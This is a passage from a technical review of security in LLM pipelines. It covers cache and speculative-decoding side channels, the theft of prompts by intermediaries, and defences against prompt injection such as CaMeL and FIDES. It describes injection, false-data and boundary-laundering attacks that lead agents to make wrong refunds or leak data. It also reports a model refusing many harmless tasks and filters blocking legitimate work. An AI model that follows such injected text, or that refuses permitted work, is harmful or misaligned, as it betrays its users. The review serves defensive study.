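Mirage keeps using the shared cache but hides the time saved. It counts how many different continuations customers have tried after each sensitive opening. Once the count passes a limit, the gateway delays replies to match the timing of uncached requests. If a cached reply is ready after 250 milliseconds and recent uncached ones took about 650, the gateway delays every token by about 400 milliseconds. If it delayed only the first token, the tokens after it would arrive in a burst and reveal the delay. The processor can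 work on other requests in the meantime.

Yan and Zhang tested Mirage against three published attacks on three families of models, using 500 samples, and the attacks did little better than random guessing. Yan and Zhang also prove a limit on how much an attacker can still learn from delayed replies. Their argument depends on the secret being hard to guess, so that the attacker must try many continuations, and they don't claim to hide the answers to the first few guesses. An attacker needs only one or two guesses to learn whether the desk approved or refused a refund, so Mirage would probably react too late.

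Mirage also depends on deciding what is sensitive, which Yan and Zhang criticise in other defences. An opening with a sensitivity of zero gets no protection. The support desk's template would be hard to classify, because thousands of honest complaints follow it with different words, and an attacker's requests trying customers' names would look much the same. If the retailer marked the template as public to avoid delays, that would also help the attacker.

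| Defence | What another customer may still learn | Main assumption | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full isolation | Nothing from cache hits | Each account belongs to one party | Slowest, since customers share no work |
| CacheSolidarity | A first hit, before the system reacts | The system recognises suspicious reuse and readable timing | Up to 30% lower latency than isolation |
| Mirage | The answers to the first few guesses | The secret takes many guesses, and the added delay looks natural | Up to 1.6 times the throughput of isolation, but replies under suspicion are as slow as uncached ones |

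The gains in the last column come from different software and workloads, so they don't show which of the two systems is faster. A service that reports the number of cached tokens in its replies, as Groq's did, would have to remove or falsify that number in addition to using delay or selective sharing.

For most pipelines, it seems simplest to share only text that is already public, such as a standard template, and isolate everything after it. The retailer would keep most of the savings from caching its refund policy without needing to detect attackers.

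### How speculative decoding works

While a cache saves time before the first token, speculative decoding speeds up the tokens that follow. Normally, a large model needs one full pass through its layers for each new token. In speculative decoding, a faster model, called the drafter, proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The large model keeps the proposed tokens before the first one it rejects, then adds one of its own.

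Jones, Yuan and Maffeis (2026), in *Speedbumps*, give the standard rule for random sampling. If the drafter proposed a token with probability $q$ and the large model gives it probability $p$, the large model accepts it with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p}{q}\right)$$

Suppose the next word can only be "approved" or "refused". The drafter gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the large model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The large model always accepts "refused" but accepts "approved" only half the time. When it rejects "approved", it writes "refused" instead. The final probability of "approved" is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, the same as the large model gave it. The drafter affects the speed of the reply but not the distribution of its words.

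The speed depends on how often the two models agree. If each proposal has a probability $r$ of acceptance and the drafter proposes five at a time, the average number of tokens per pass is

$$1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + r^4 + r^5$$

This is about 3.7 when $r$ is 0.8 and 2.0 when $r$ is 0.5.

### What acceptance patterns reveal

Because the speed depends on the text, it can reveal something about the text. A stock phrase such as "thank you for contacting us" is easy for the drafter to predict, so several tokens arrive together. An unusual surname may arrive one token at a time. Besides using packet sizes, someone watching the encrypted traffic could record this timing and compare it with the timing of known replies.

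Jones and colleagues cite two earlier demonstrations. Carlini and Nasr showed that timing differences from speculative decoding and similar shortcuts can leak information about users' questions. Wei and colleagues used acceptance patterns to identify questions. Wei and colleagues also found that drafters that copy their proposals from a store of existing text can leak its contents. If a reply suddenly speeds up, the store may contain the same passage, so an attacker doesn't need to recognise the whole reply. This matters most if the store holds private documents.

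Sending each reply all at once hides this timing pattern and the packet sizes, but the total time still depends slightly on how many proposed tokens the model accepted.

### Inputs that slow the model down

An attacker can also try to make the two models predict different tokens. Replies then take longer and use more computing time, even if their wording hardly changes.

*Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that adds a short string of tokens, found by automated search, to the prompt. The researchers optimised the string on school mathematics problems for a pair of Qwen2.5 models, then used the same string on two other tasks. The lengths in the table are estimated by multiplying average time by average speed.

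| Task | Seconds per answer | Tokens per second | Estimated length in tokens | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 26.1 to 42.3 | 81.2 to 51.9 | 2,115 to 2,195 | 82.1% to 80.2% correct |
| Programming | 13.1 to 31.8 | 80.5 to 55.9 | 1,058 to 1,777 | 82.9% to 68.3% correct |
| News summaries | 34.7 to 45.2 | 37.7 to 30.6 | 1,308 to 1,383 | Word overlap with a reference fell from 0.227 to 0.048 |

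On mathematics, answers took 62% longer with little loss of accuracy, and nearly all of the increase came from slower decoding. Two more advanced ways of checking proposals didn't help, with increases of 65% and 66%. On programming, answers took 142% longer. Wang and colleagues attribute this to frequent rejections, but judging by the estimated lengths, the larger part of the increase probably came from answers being about two thirds longer. The summaries became almost useless, so somebody would notice the problem.

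Jones and colleagues tested seven kinds of speculative decoding on three tasks. With greedy decoding, their main attack cut the speed-up by 12% to 37%, depending on the task. A 37% cut would reduce a threefold speed-up to 1.9-fold. In the worst case, the large model needed 3.2 times as many passes per token. With random sampling, some attacks made speculative decoding slower than not using it.

The two groups disagree about whether such an attack can go unnoticed. Jones and colleagues found that the attack lost most of its slowdown when it had to preserve the quality of the answers. The placement of the added text may partly explain the disagreement. Jones and colleagues kept it inside the document that the application was processing, which is where an attacker sending a hostile invoice would have to put it. According to them, the other group's template put it after the marker that opens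 the assistant's turn, which gives more control over the reply but isn't normally available to an outsider. Jones and colleagues' result is therefore probably the better guide for the support desk.

Both attacks also require a copy of the large model for the search, and most versions need details of the drafter. An attacker can realistically get these if the target company hosts an open-weight model with standard software, but it is much harder if the model is private. Jones and colleagues found that attacks transferred only partially to models the attacker hadn't optimised for.

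The cost falls mainly on whoever pays for the processors. Customers who pay by the token are charged the same for a slow token as for a fast one, so their bills would rise only if the replies got longer, although Wang and colleagues warn that such applications could run up large bills. A company running its own servers could limit the damage by tracking how many proposals the model accepts and turning off speculative decoding for a request when it stops saving time.

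### Intermediaries that read the prompt

Caches and acceptance patterns are side channels, because an attacker has to infer information from delays. An employee or intruder at a company that handles the request may be able to read and copy the whole prompt directly. Encryption protects the prompt on its way to each company, but a gateway or model host normally decrypts it to process the request.

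Between July and November 2026, a team led by HD Moore at the security company Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services to test how often this happens. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* gives the most detailed account of the method that Dragos published on November 19. Each prompt contained canaries, which are fake secrets that no legitimate system has reason to use. They included unique web links and working keys to empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts. When someone used a canary, Dragos could trace it to the exact prompt, model, gateway and privacy setting.

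Dragos also mapped the routes that requests took. Each request included the address of an image on Dragos's own server, so Dragos could detect any system that fetched the image. It sent slightly malformed requests too, because each gateway added its own wrapping to the error message it received from the next one. Of about 2,000 routes, several hundred included a system that Dragos couldn't identify.

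The most serious finding was that attackers were stealing data from three hosting companies without the companies' knowledge. In the largest theft, during a few short periods in late October, attackers copied every request Dragos sent to one host, including a couple of hundred AWS keys. They tried some keys within hours and used them in tens of thousands of requests to AWS. The host had rejected some of the stolen prompts before they reached a model, so Dragos concludes that the attackers copied requests as they entered the host's systems. The host hasn't confirmed this. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, adds that the hosts were processing real customers' requests at the same time, so the attackers almost certainly took those too.

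Other leaks happened without a break-in, when some sellers on an open marketplace for model access offered the lowest price and turned on logging to collect their customers' prompts. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* describes how Moore sent identical requests containing secrets through different resellers to see which routes led to someone using those secrets. One person on a home connection in France took passwords from two prompts and typed them into a login screen by hand.

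The third finding was that systems at a Chinese AI laboratory, which Dragos didn't name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to the laboratory's models between July and October. The share was about two thirds among prompts marked "no data collection" or "Zero Data Retention", so the settings made no visible difference. Opening a link doesn't prove that the laboratory kept the prompt, because software might open links automatically when a prompt arrives. But 24 days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted its link in a workplace chat, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so the full prompt must have been stored somewhere.

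Canaries rarely give false alarms, because each secret appears in only one request. But they miss many thefts, because a thief who reads a prompt and ignores the key leaves no trace. The experiment therefore gives only a minimum number of thefts. It also provides no basis for estimating the share of ordinary prompts that leak, because Dragos chose which services to test and the largest theft was confined to a few periods at one host.

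OpenRouter responded on November 22 by removing three providers and withdrawing the Zero Data Retention label from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution. It said the tests had found no breach of its own systems. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* and IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商*, both relying on a report by BleepingComputer, name the three as Together AI, Phala and Novita. According to ENTER.CO, each lost control of prompts in a different way:

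- Together AI said that an AI coding agent had exposed a login credential, which let an outsider download stored samples of prompts from June and July.
- Phala said that an attacker had compromised a server handling requests for a DeepSeek model on October 21 and 22, and possibly until November 8.
- Novita said that a routing mistake had sent some requests to the model developer MiniMax between May 28 and November 11.

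Novita described an error, not a break-in, so these may not be the three companies that Dragos found attackers in but hasn't named.

Cache isolation, padding and delays can't prevent any of this, because the intermediary receives the prompt itself. Moore explains in Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". He recommends running the model in-house where possible, and otherwise using a major provider directly. Direct access also avoids the shared credentials that Fahey found. Using one's own credentials through OpenRouter fixes the shared-cache problem, but the same companies still read the prompt.

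Software can also remove passwords and keys before a prompt leaves the company, because they have recognisable formats. The support desk could do the same with card numbers and replace the customer's name and address with an order number. It still has to send the complaint itself to the model, so somebody outside the retailer will be able to read it unless the retailer runs the model itself. The retailer could check on those outsiders by planting a few canaries in test complaints, which would cost little.

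## Pipeline designs that limit the harm of a wrong or hijacked output

If the retailer runs the model itself, no outside company reads its prompts, but the model can still request a wrong refund or follow an instruction in an invoice. A builder can prepare by assuming that some output will be wrong or controlled by an attacker, and deciding what that output can affect.

### The dual-model pattern

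In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant's work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and can call tools, but it never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model with no tools reads that text instead. Ordinary code stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable and gives the privileged model only the variable's name. For example, if an email contains an instruction to delete the whole inbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model has no tool for deleting email.

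This protects the choice of actions but not the data in them. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the quarantined model looks up Bob's address in the meeting notes. If an attacker has put a different address in the notes, the privileged model still makes the right tool call, but the document goes to the attacker. Willison later acknowledged a flaw in the pattern and welcomed Google DeepMind's CaMeL system as a way to address it.

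### CaMeL: a fixed program and permissions on values

Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL in 2025. The name is short for "capabilities for machine learning". Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it handles a request:

1. A privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
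2. An interpreter runs the program. It puts tool results into variables, and the privileged model never sees them.
3. If the plan needs something from untrusted text, such as a name in an email, the interpreter sends the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools.
4. The interpreter attaches permissions, called capabilities, to every value. They record where the value came from and who may read it.
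5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code inspects the arguments and their capabilities, and allows or denies the call.

In one example, the plan reads the messages in a chat channel, has the quarantined model extract Bob's email address, and sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address. A hostile message in the channel can't add a step, because the privileged model wrote the plan before anything read the messages. The hostile message could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address, but a policy that requires a trusted recipient would block the call. That policy would also block a call using Bob's real address, because it came from the same channel.

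Untrusted data can also influence which of the plan's existing branches the program takes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. If a plan contains one branch that approves a refund and another that refuses it, a hostile invoice may be able to determine which one runs.

CaMeL checks each tool call separately, so it has no natural way to express a rule about the whole plan. Nikolaou and colleagues add a program that examines every path through the plan before anything runs. For the support desk, a rule that no refund may happen before the order check would be

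$$A[\neg \text{refund}\ U\ \text{order checked}]$$

Here $A$ means "on every path" and $U$ means "until". If some path breaks the rule, the privileged model receives a description of that path and rewrites the plan. In a test with seven deliberately unsafe plans for a security team's assistant, this check caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The test used rules that CaMeL wasn't built to express, so the result shows that the check can enforce a new kind of rule but doesn't measure how often real plans break one. Some rules depend on facts that are unknown until the plan runs, such as who can currently read a shared file. The check could fully reproduce 22 of 28 security policies for tools that take actions.

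### FIDES: labels for trust and confidentiality

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system from Microsoft whose planner chooses one tool call at a time, as an ordinary agent does, rather than fixing the whole program in advance. The surrounding program keeps track of what the planner has read.

Every piece of data has two labels. One records whether it is trusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted, as with the provenance labels for stored text. The other lists the people who may read it. If a reply combines data from two sources, only people on both lists may read it. At the support desk, a reply that drew on tickets from two customers, Ann and Ben, would have the readers

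$$\{\text{Ann}, \text{staff}\} \cap \{\text{Ben}, \text{staff}\} = \{\text{staff}\}$$

so the program couldn't send it to either customer.

Two basic policies use these labels. The first allows a tool call with serious consequences, such as a payment, only if the decision to make it and its arguments come from trusted data. The second allows a call that sends information out only if every recipient may read that information. A developer can apply either or both to a given tool, and can let some arguments, such as the body of a message, come from untrusted data.

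These rules alone would stop most useful work, because one untrusted email in the context would block every later payment. FIDES therefore stores untrusted fields in variables and shows the planner only the variable names. The planner can pass a variable to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. It can also read the variable itself, but this makes the context untrusted and restricts later calls.

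The program can also limit the form of the quarantined model's answer. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, which is too little to convey an instruction. A policy could therefore let the planner act on the model's answer to "does this email ask for a meeting?" while keeping the untrusted email itself hidden from the planner. Costa and colleagues describe this feature but left it out of their benchmark tests because most of the tasks didn't need it.

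Their formal guarantee covers data that the agent passes on directly. An observer could still infer something from the agent's choice of tools, and the guarantee doesn't cover timing or packet sizes.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 real attack successes against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off, and none with them on. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

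| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES completes more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same policies, except in travel. But its average completion rate over the four groups is 50%, compared with 84% for an agent that has no policies, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the loss as modest. The most favourable figure, a loss of 6.3%, comes from a stronger model, o1, with the policy checks switched off. Questions to the quarantined model also take extra time and tokens, though Costa and colleagues don't measure how much.

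Many of the banking failures were unavoidable because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies exist to prevent. Complaints to the support desk raise the same problem.

CaMeL has similar drawbacks. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, it completed 49 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. In 22 cases, both CaMeL and their extended version ran a plan that didn't accomplish the task, which a better planning model might fix. Both versions also blocked 17 harmless tasks.

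### When one protected agent instructs another

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each runs CaMeL. In their demonstration, a user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, and another could send Slack messages and emails. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

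The first two agents kept the instruction in variables, away from their planners. But the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treated the whole request as its user's words, so it added the attacker's email to its plan. The researchers call this boundary laundering, a form of secondary injection.

One design gives each request between agents two separate parts, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data part never reaches the receiving planner.

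In AssetOpsBench, a coordinator delegates professional work to four specialised agents. Running CaMeL in each agent lowered task completion on 112 tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Separating instructions from data lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. The tests included no policies on data, so the results show how well the system protects the plan but not whether it would catch a false address or amount.

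### Applying a fixed workflow to the refund

CaMeL and FIDES both assume that the user is trustworthy. The support desk can't assume this, because a customer may be the attacker. Its trusted instructions come from the developer and are the same for every complaint, so the developer can write the plan once, in ordinary code, and doesn't need a planning model at all:

1. Code confirms the customer's identity and finds the order.
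2. A quarantined model reads the complaint and the invoice, and returns an item from the order and a fault from a fixed list.
3. Code applies the refund policy to that item and fault.
4. Code looks up the item's price in the order record and refunds it to the original card.
5. Another model call with no tools writes the reply, using the complaint and the decision.

This stops an invoice that tells the model to refund someone else's order or email another customer's address to a stranger. The workflow has no step for either action, and no model can add one. If the order has two items and the list has five faults, the quarantined model can give only ten different answers, so a hostile invoice has at most

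$$\log_2 10 \approx 3.3 \text{ bits}$$

of influence over the decision. The attacker can still use those bits to report a fault in a kettle that works.

A wrong amount can get through more easily if the order record has no prices, for instance because an outside seller handled the sale. The quarantined model would then have to extract the amount from the invoice. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' policies for payments forbids this:

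$$AG\left(\text{send money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted})\right)$$

The rule forbids a plan from sending money if the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted data. This would block every amount taken from an invoice, including correct ones. To issue any refunds, the developer would have to relax the rule, perhaps by trusting invoices from verified sellers.

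Suppose the earlier invoice for a kettle and a toaster is genuine and comes from a verified seller. If the quarantined model returns the total instead of the kettle's price, the desk again refunds too much. The plan is unchanged, the amount comes from a trusted source, and the money goes to the right customer, so none of the policies blocks the payment. Labels record where a number came from but not whether it is the right number for the task. The program needs a separate check on the amount, such as comparing it with the kettle's line on the invoice, and even that check depends on reading the invoice correctly.

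### False data that looks like a trusted record

An attacker can also cause such errors deliberately. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes hostile text that imitates the structure of the surrounding data, so that a model mistakes part of it for a trusted field. The text contains no instructions. For example, a complaint could include what looks like the end of the message, followed by a second message from staff confirming the refund.

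Ordinary software escapes the quotation marks and brackets in untrusted text so that a parser doesn't treat them as structure. But a language model may still read the escaped characters as the start of a new record. Choi and colleagues found that even a dollar sign in place of a quotation mark often had this effect.

They added 108 such attacks to AgentDojo and ran them on GPT-5.2 with various defences.

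| Defence | False-data attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The model's own training | 49.1% |
| Input filter | 50.0% |
| Second model that compares actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| Plan written before reading the data | 40.7% |
| Unpredictable codes added to field names | 28.7% |
| Dual-model pattern (CaMeL without policies) | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with policies | 23.1% |
| Rules limiting tool calls and their arguments | 22.2% |
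| CaMeL with strict tracking | 0% |

No more than 0.7% of 935 ordinary instruction injections succeeded against the same defences. The false-data attacks succeeded far more often because the agent kept doing what the user had asked, but with the wrong data.

The result for CaMeL with policies is partly due to a bug. When the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool result, the value lost its untrusted label. Anyone who adopts one of these systems should therefore test whether values keep their labels at every step.

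Strict tracking also accounts for indirect influence, such as an untrusted value determining which branch of the program runs. It stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without the added defences. The unpredictable field codes kept completion at 83.3%, and the rules on tool calls kept it at 81.4%. Either of these seems a sensible addition to a pipeline that can't tolerate so large a drop in completed tasks, but neither is safe enough as the only protection for payments.

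### Other limits on what each stage can reach

Developers can apply some of these ideas without a research system. Least privilege means giving each stage only the permissions it needs. At the support desk, the model that reads invoices would have no tools, retrieval could read records but not change them, and only the payment code would hold the payment credentials. The table compares least privilege with three other restrictions, assuming an attacker controls a model's output.

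| Restriction | Harm still possible at the support desk | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | A wrong choice of item or fault | Staff have to handle unusual complaints |
| Least privilege | Misuse of a permission that the stage really needs | Developers have to review permissions whenever a stage changes |
| Keeping private data away from outgoing channels | A wrong refund or a false statement in the reply | Replies can't draw on other customers' cases |
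| Human approval | Whatever a hurried or misled person approves | Staff time and slower refunds |

Costa and colleagues tested a simple form of least privilege, in which a model removes the tools that the task doesn't need before the agent starts. This cut real attack successes from 152 to 20 without labels or a quarantined model. It can't help when the attack and the task need the same tool, such as the refund tool at a refund desk. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes the same limit in sandboxes. If the sandbox permits email, an injected prompt can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible message.

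The developer can separate private data from outgoing channels by giving no stage access to both. The call that writes the reply to a customer would receive only that customer's records, so even a fully hijacked reply couldn't contain anyone else's address. This works best when the developer can tell in advance which records a stage needs. An open-ended assistant with access to a whole mailbox needs something closer to FIDES's reader labels.

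### Human approval and approval fatigue

Many agents ask a person before taking any consequential action. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that security labels can reduce these requests, because the agent needs to ask only when a policy doesn't already permit the action. In the paper's AgentDojo tests with o3-mini, an ordinary agent asked for approval 48.2 times over its completed tasks, while FIDES, which uses such labels, asked 18.8 times. Their completion rates were similar.

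PRUDENTIA, a successor to FIDES, gives its planner the labels and policies so that it can avoid actions that would need approval. With o4-mini, this reduced approvals from 36.8 to 19.2, while task completion fell slightly, from 75.7% to 73.2%. PRUDENTIA can also ask a person to endorse a document once instead of approving each action that follows from it, so an email containing ten tasks would need one request instead of ten.

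Endorsing a document carries more risk than approving a single action, because everything in the document becomes trusted. An employee who endorses an invoice after checking the seller's name may also have endorsed a false price. For refunds, it seems better to ask staff to approve the amount and the item.

People who see many approval requests may start accepting them without reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue or confirmation fatigue. Kolluri and colleagues support this concern with studies from 2011 and 2016, before LLM agents existed. They ran their own tests without human reviewers and assumed that a person would stop every harmful action. The concern is plausible, but these results don't show how often people approve a hijacked agent's requests.

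Choi and colleagues also found a problem with approval that could affect even a careful reviewer. They forged a comment on a software project to look as if the project's maintainer had written it. Three coding agents read it and asked permission to run the attacker's command, explaining that the maintainer had recommended it. The researchers expect many users would approve, though they infer this from what appeared on the screen. In their benchmark, the model that compared actions with the user's request sent 14 of the 108 attacks to a human, but gave the right reason for only one.

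An approval screen should therefore show facts that don't come from the model. For a refund, ordinary code could display the order record, the original invoice and the requested amount side by side. If the screen showed only the model's summary, the reviewer would probably repeat the model's mistake.

### Better-trained models or guarantees from design

Some builders rely mainly on models trained to resist injection, with filters as a backup, while others want a design that stays safe even if the model obeys every hostile instruction. Results from recent models have strengthened the case for training. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 fixed attacks on several models without CaMeL. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5.

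A model can have a low attack success rate without recognising attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the weakest model in the test, completed only 27.8% of ordinary tasks, so its attack success rate of 2.1% is probably low because it often failed at the attacker's task too. Peters-Gill and colleagues also report that Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark looked like a security test. That count is hard to reconcile with the 69.1% completion rate in their own table, but frequent refusals would also reduce the number of successful attacks.

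GPT-5.5's perfect score is stronger evidence, but it covers only attacks written in advance, not adaptive ones. *AutoDojo* (2026), which generates new attacks, tested both kinds on DeepSeek-v4-Pro with a filter called PIGuard. The filter stopped all the fixed attacks, but 8.2% of the generated ones succeeded. Kolluri and colleagues cite a study by Nasr and colleagues that broke a combination of two training-based defences 100% of the time and 12 other defences with similar ease. The automated attack on DataFilter, described earlier, fits this pattern.

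Filters can also stop models from completing harmless tasks. PIGuard lowered DeepSeek's completion rate on such tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%, about as large a drop as FIDES caused on GPT-4o. Builders who reject system-level designs for blocking too much legitimate work should measure their filters the same way.

Choi and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against relying on training alone. With no added defence, GPT-5.2 followed only 0.2% of the ordinary injections, but the false-data attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time. Training had taught the model to resist one kind of attack but left it vulnerable to the other. A design that restricts where data can go doesn't depend on predicting the attacker's wording.

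The main objection to such designs is that they make agents less useful. *Learning to Inject* (2026), which trains a model to write injections, acknowledges that its attack does not cover CaMeL's fixed plans, but argues that agents are useful because they can change course after reading something new. The results for strict tracking support this objection, because an assistant that completes about a third of its tasks would be hard to sell even if it were safe.

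Kolluri and colleagues reply that the usual comparison is unfair because it compares a protected agent working alone with an unprotected one that can act without permission. If a person must approve every consequential action, as in many products, the ordinary agent with o3-mini completes only 24.3% of tasks without help, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for PRUDENTIA. This is a good argument for companies that already require approval, but it won't persuade those that let their agents act freely and accept the risk.

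The right design depends on how much freedom the task requires. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash, generated attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the agent and 13.9% when the user specified the task fully. A refund desk can specify nearly everything, so a fixed workflow limits its usefulness little. For an assistant that has to handle whatever arrives in a mailbox, no tested design offers strong protection while staying close to normal usefulness. Builders will probably have to combine a well-trained model with narrow permissions and occasional human approval.

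Better training of the quarantined model would still help the support desk. The workflow limits its output to ten answers, but whether the model picks the right one depends on how well it interprets the complaint and avoids being misled by the claims in it.
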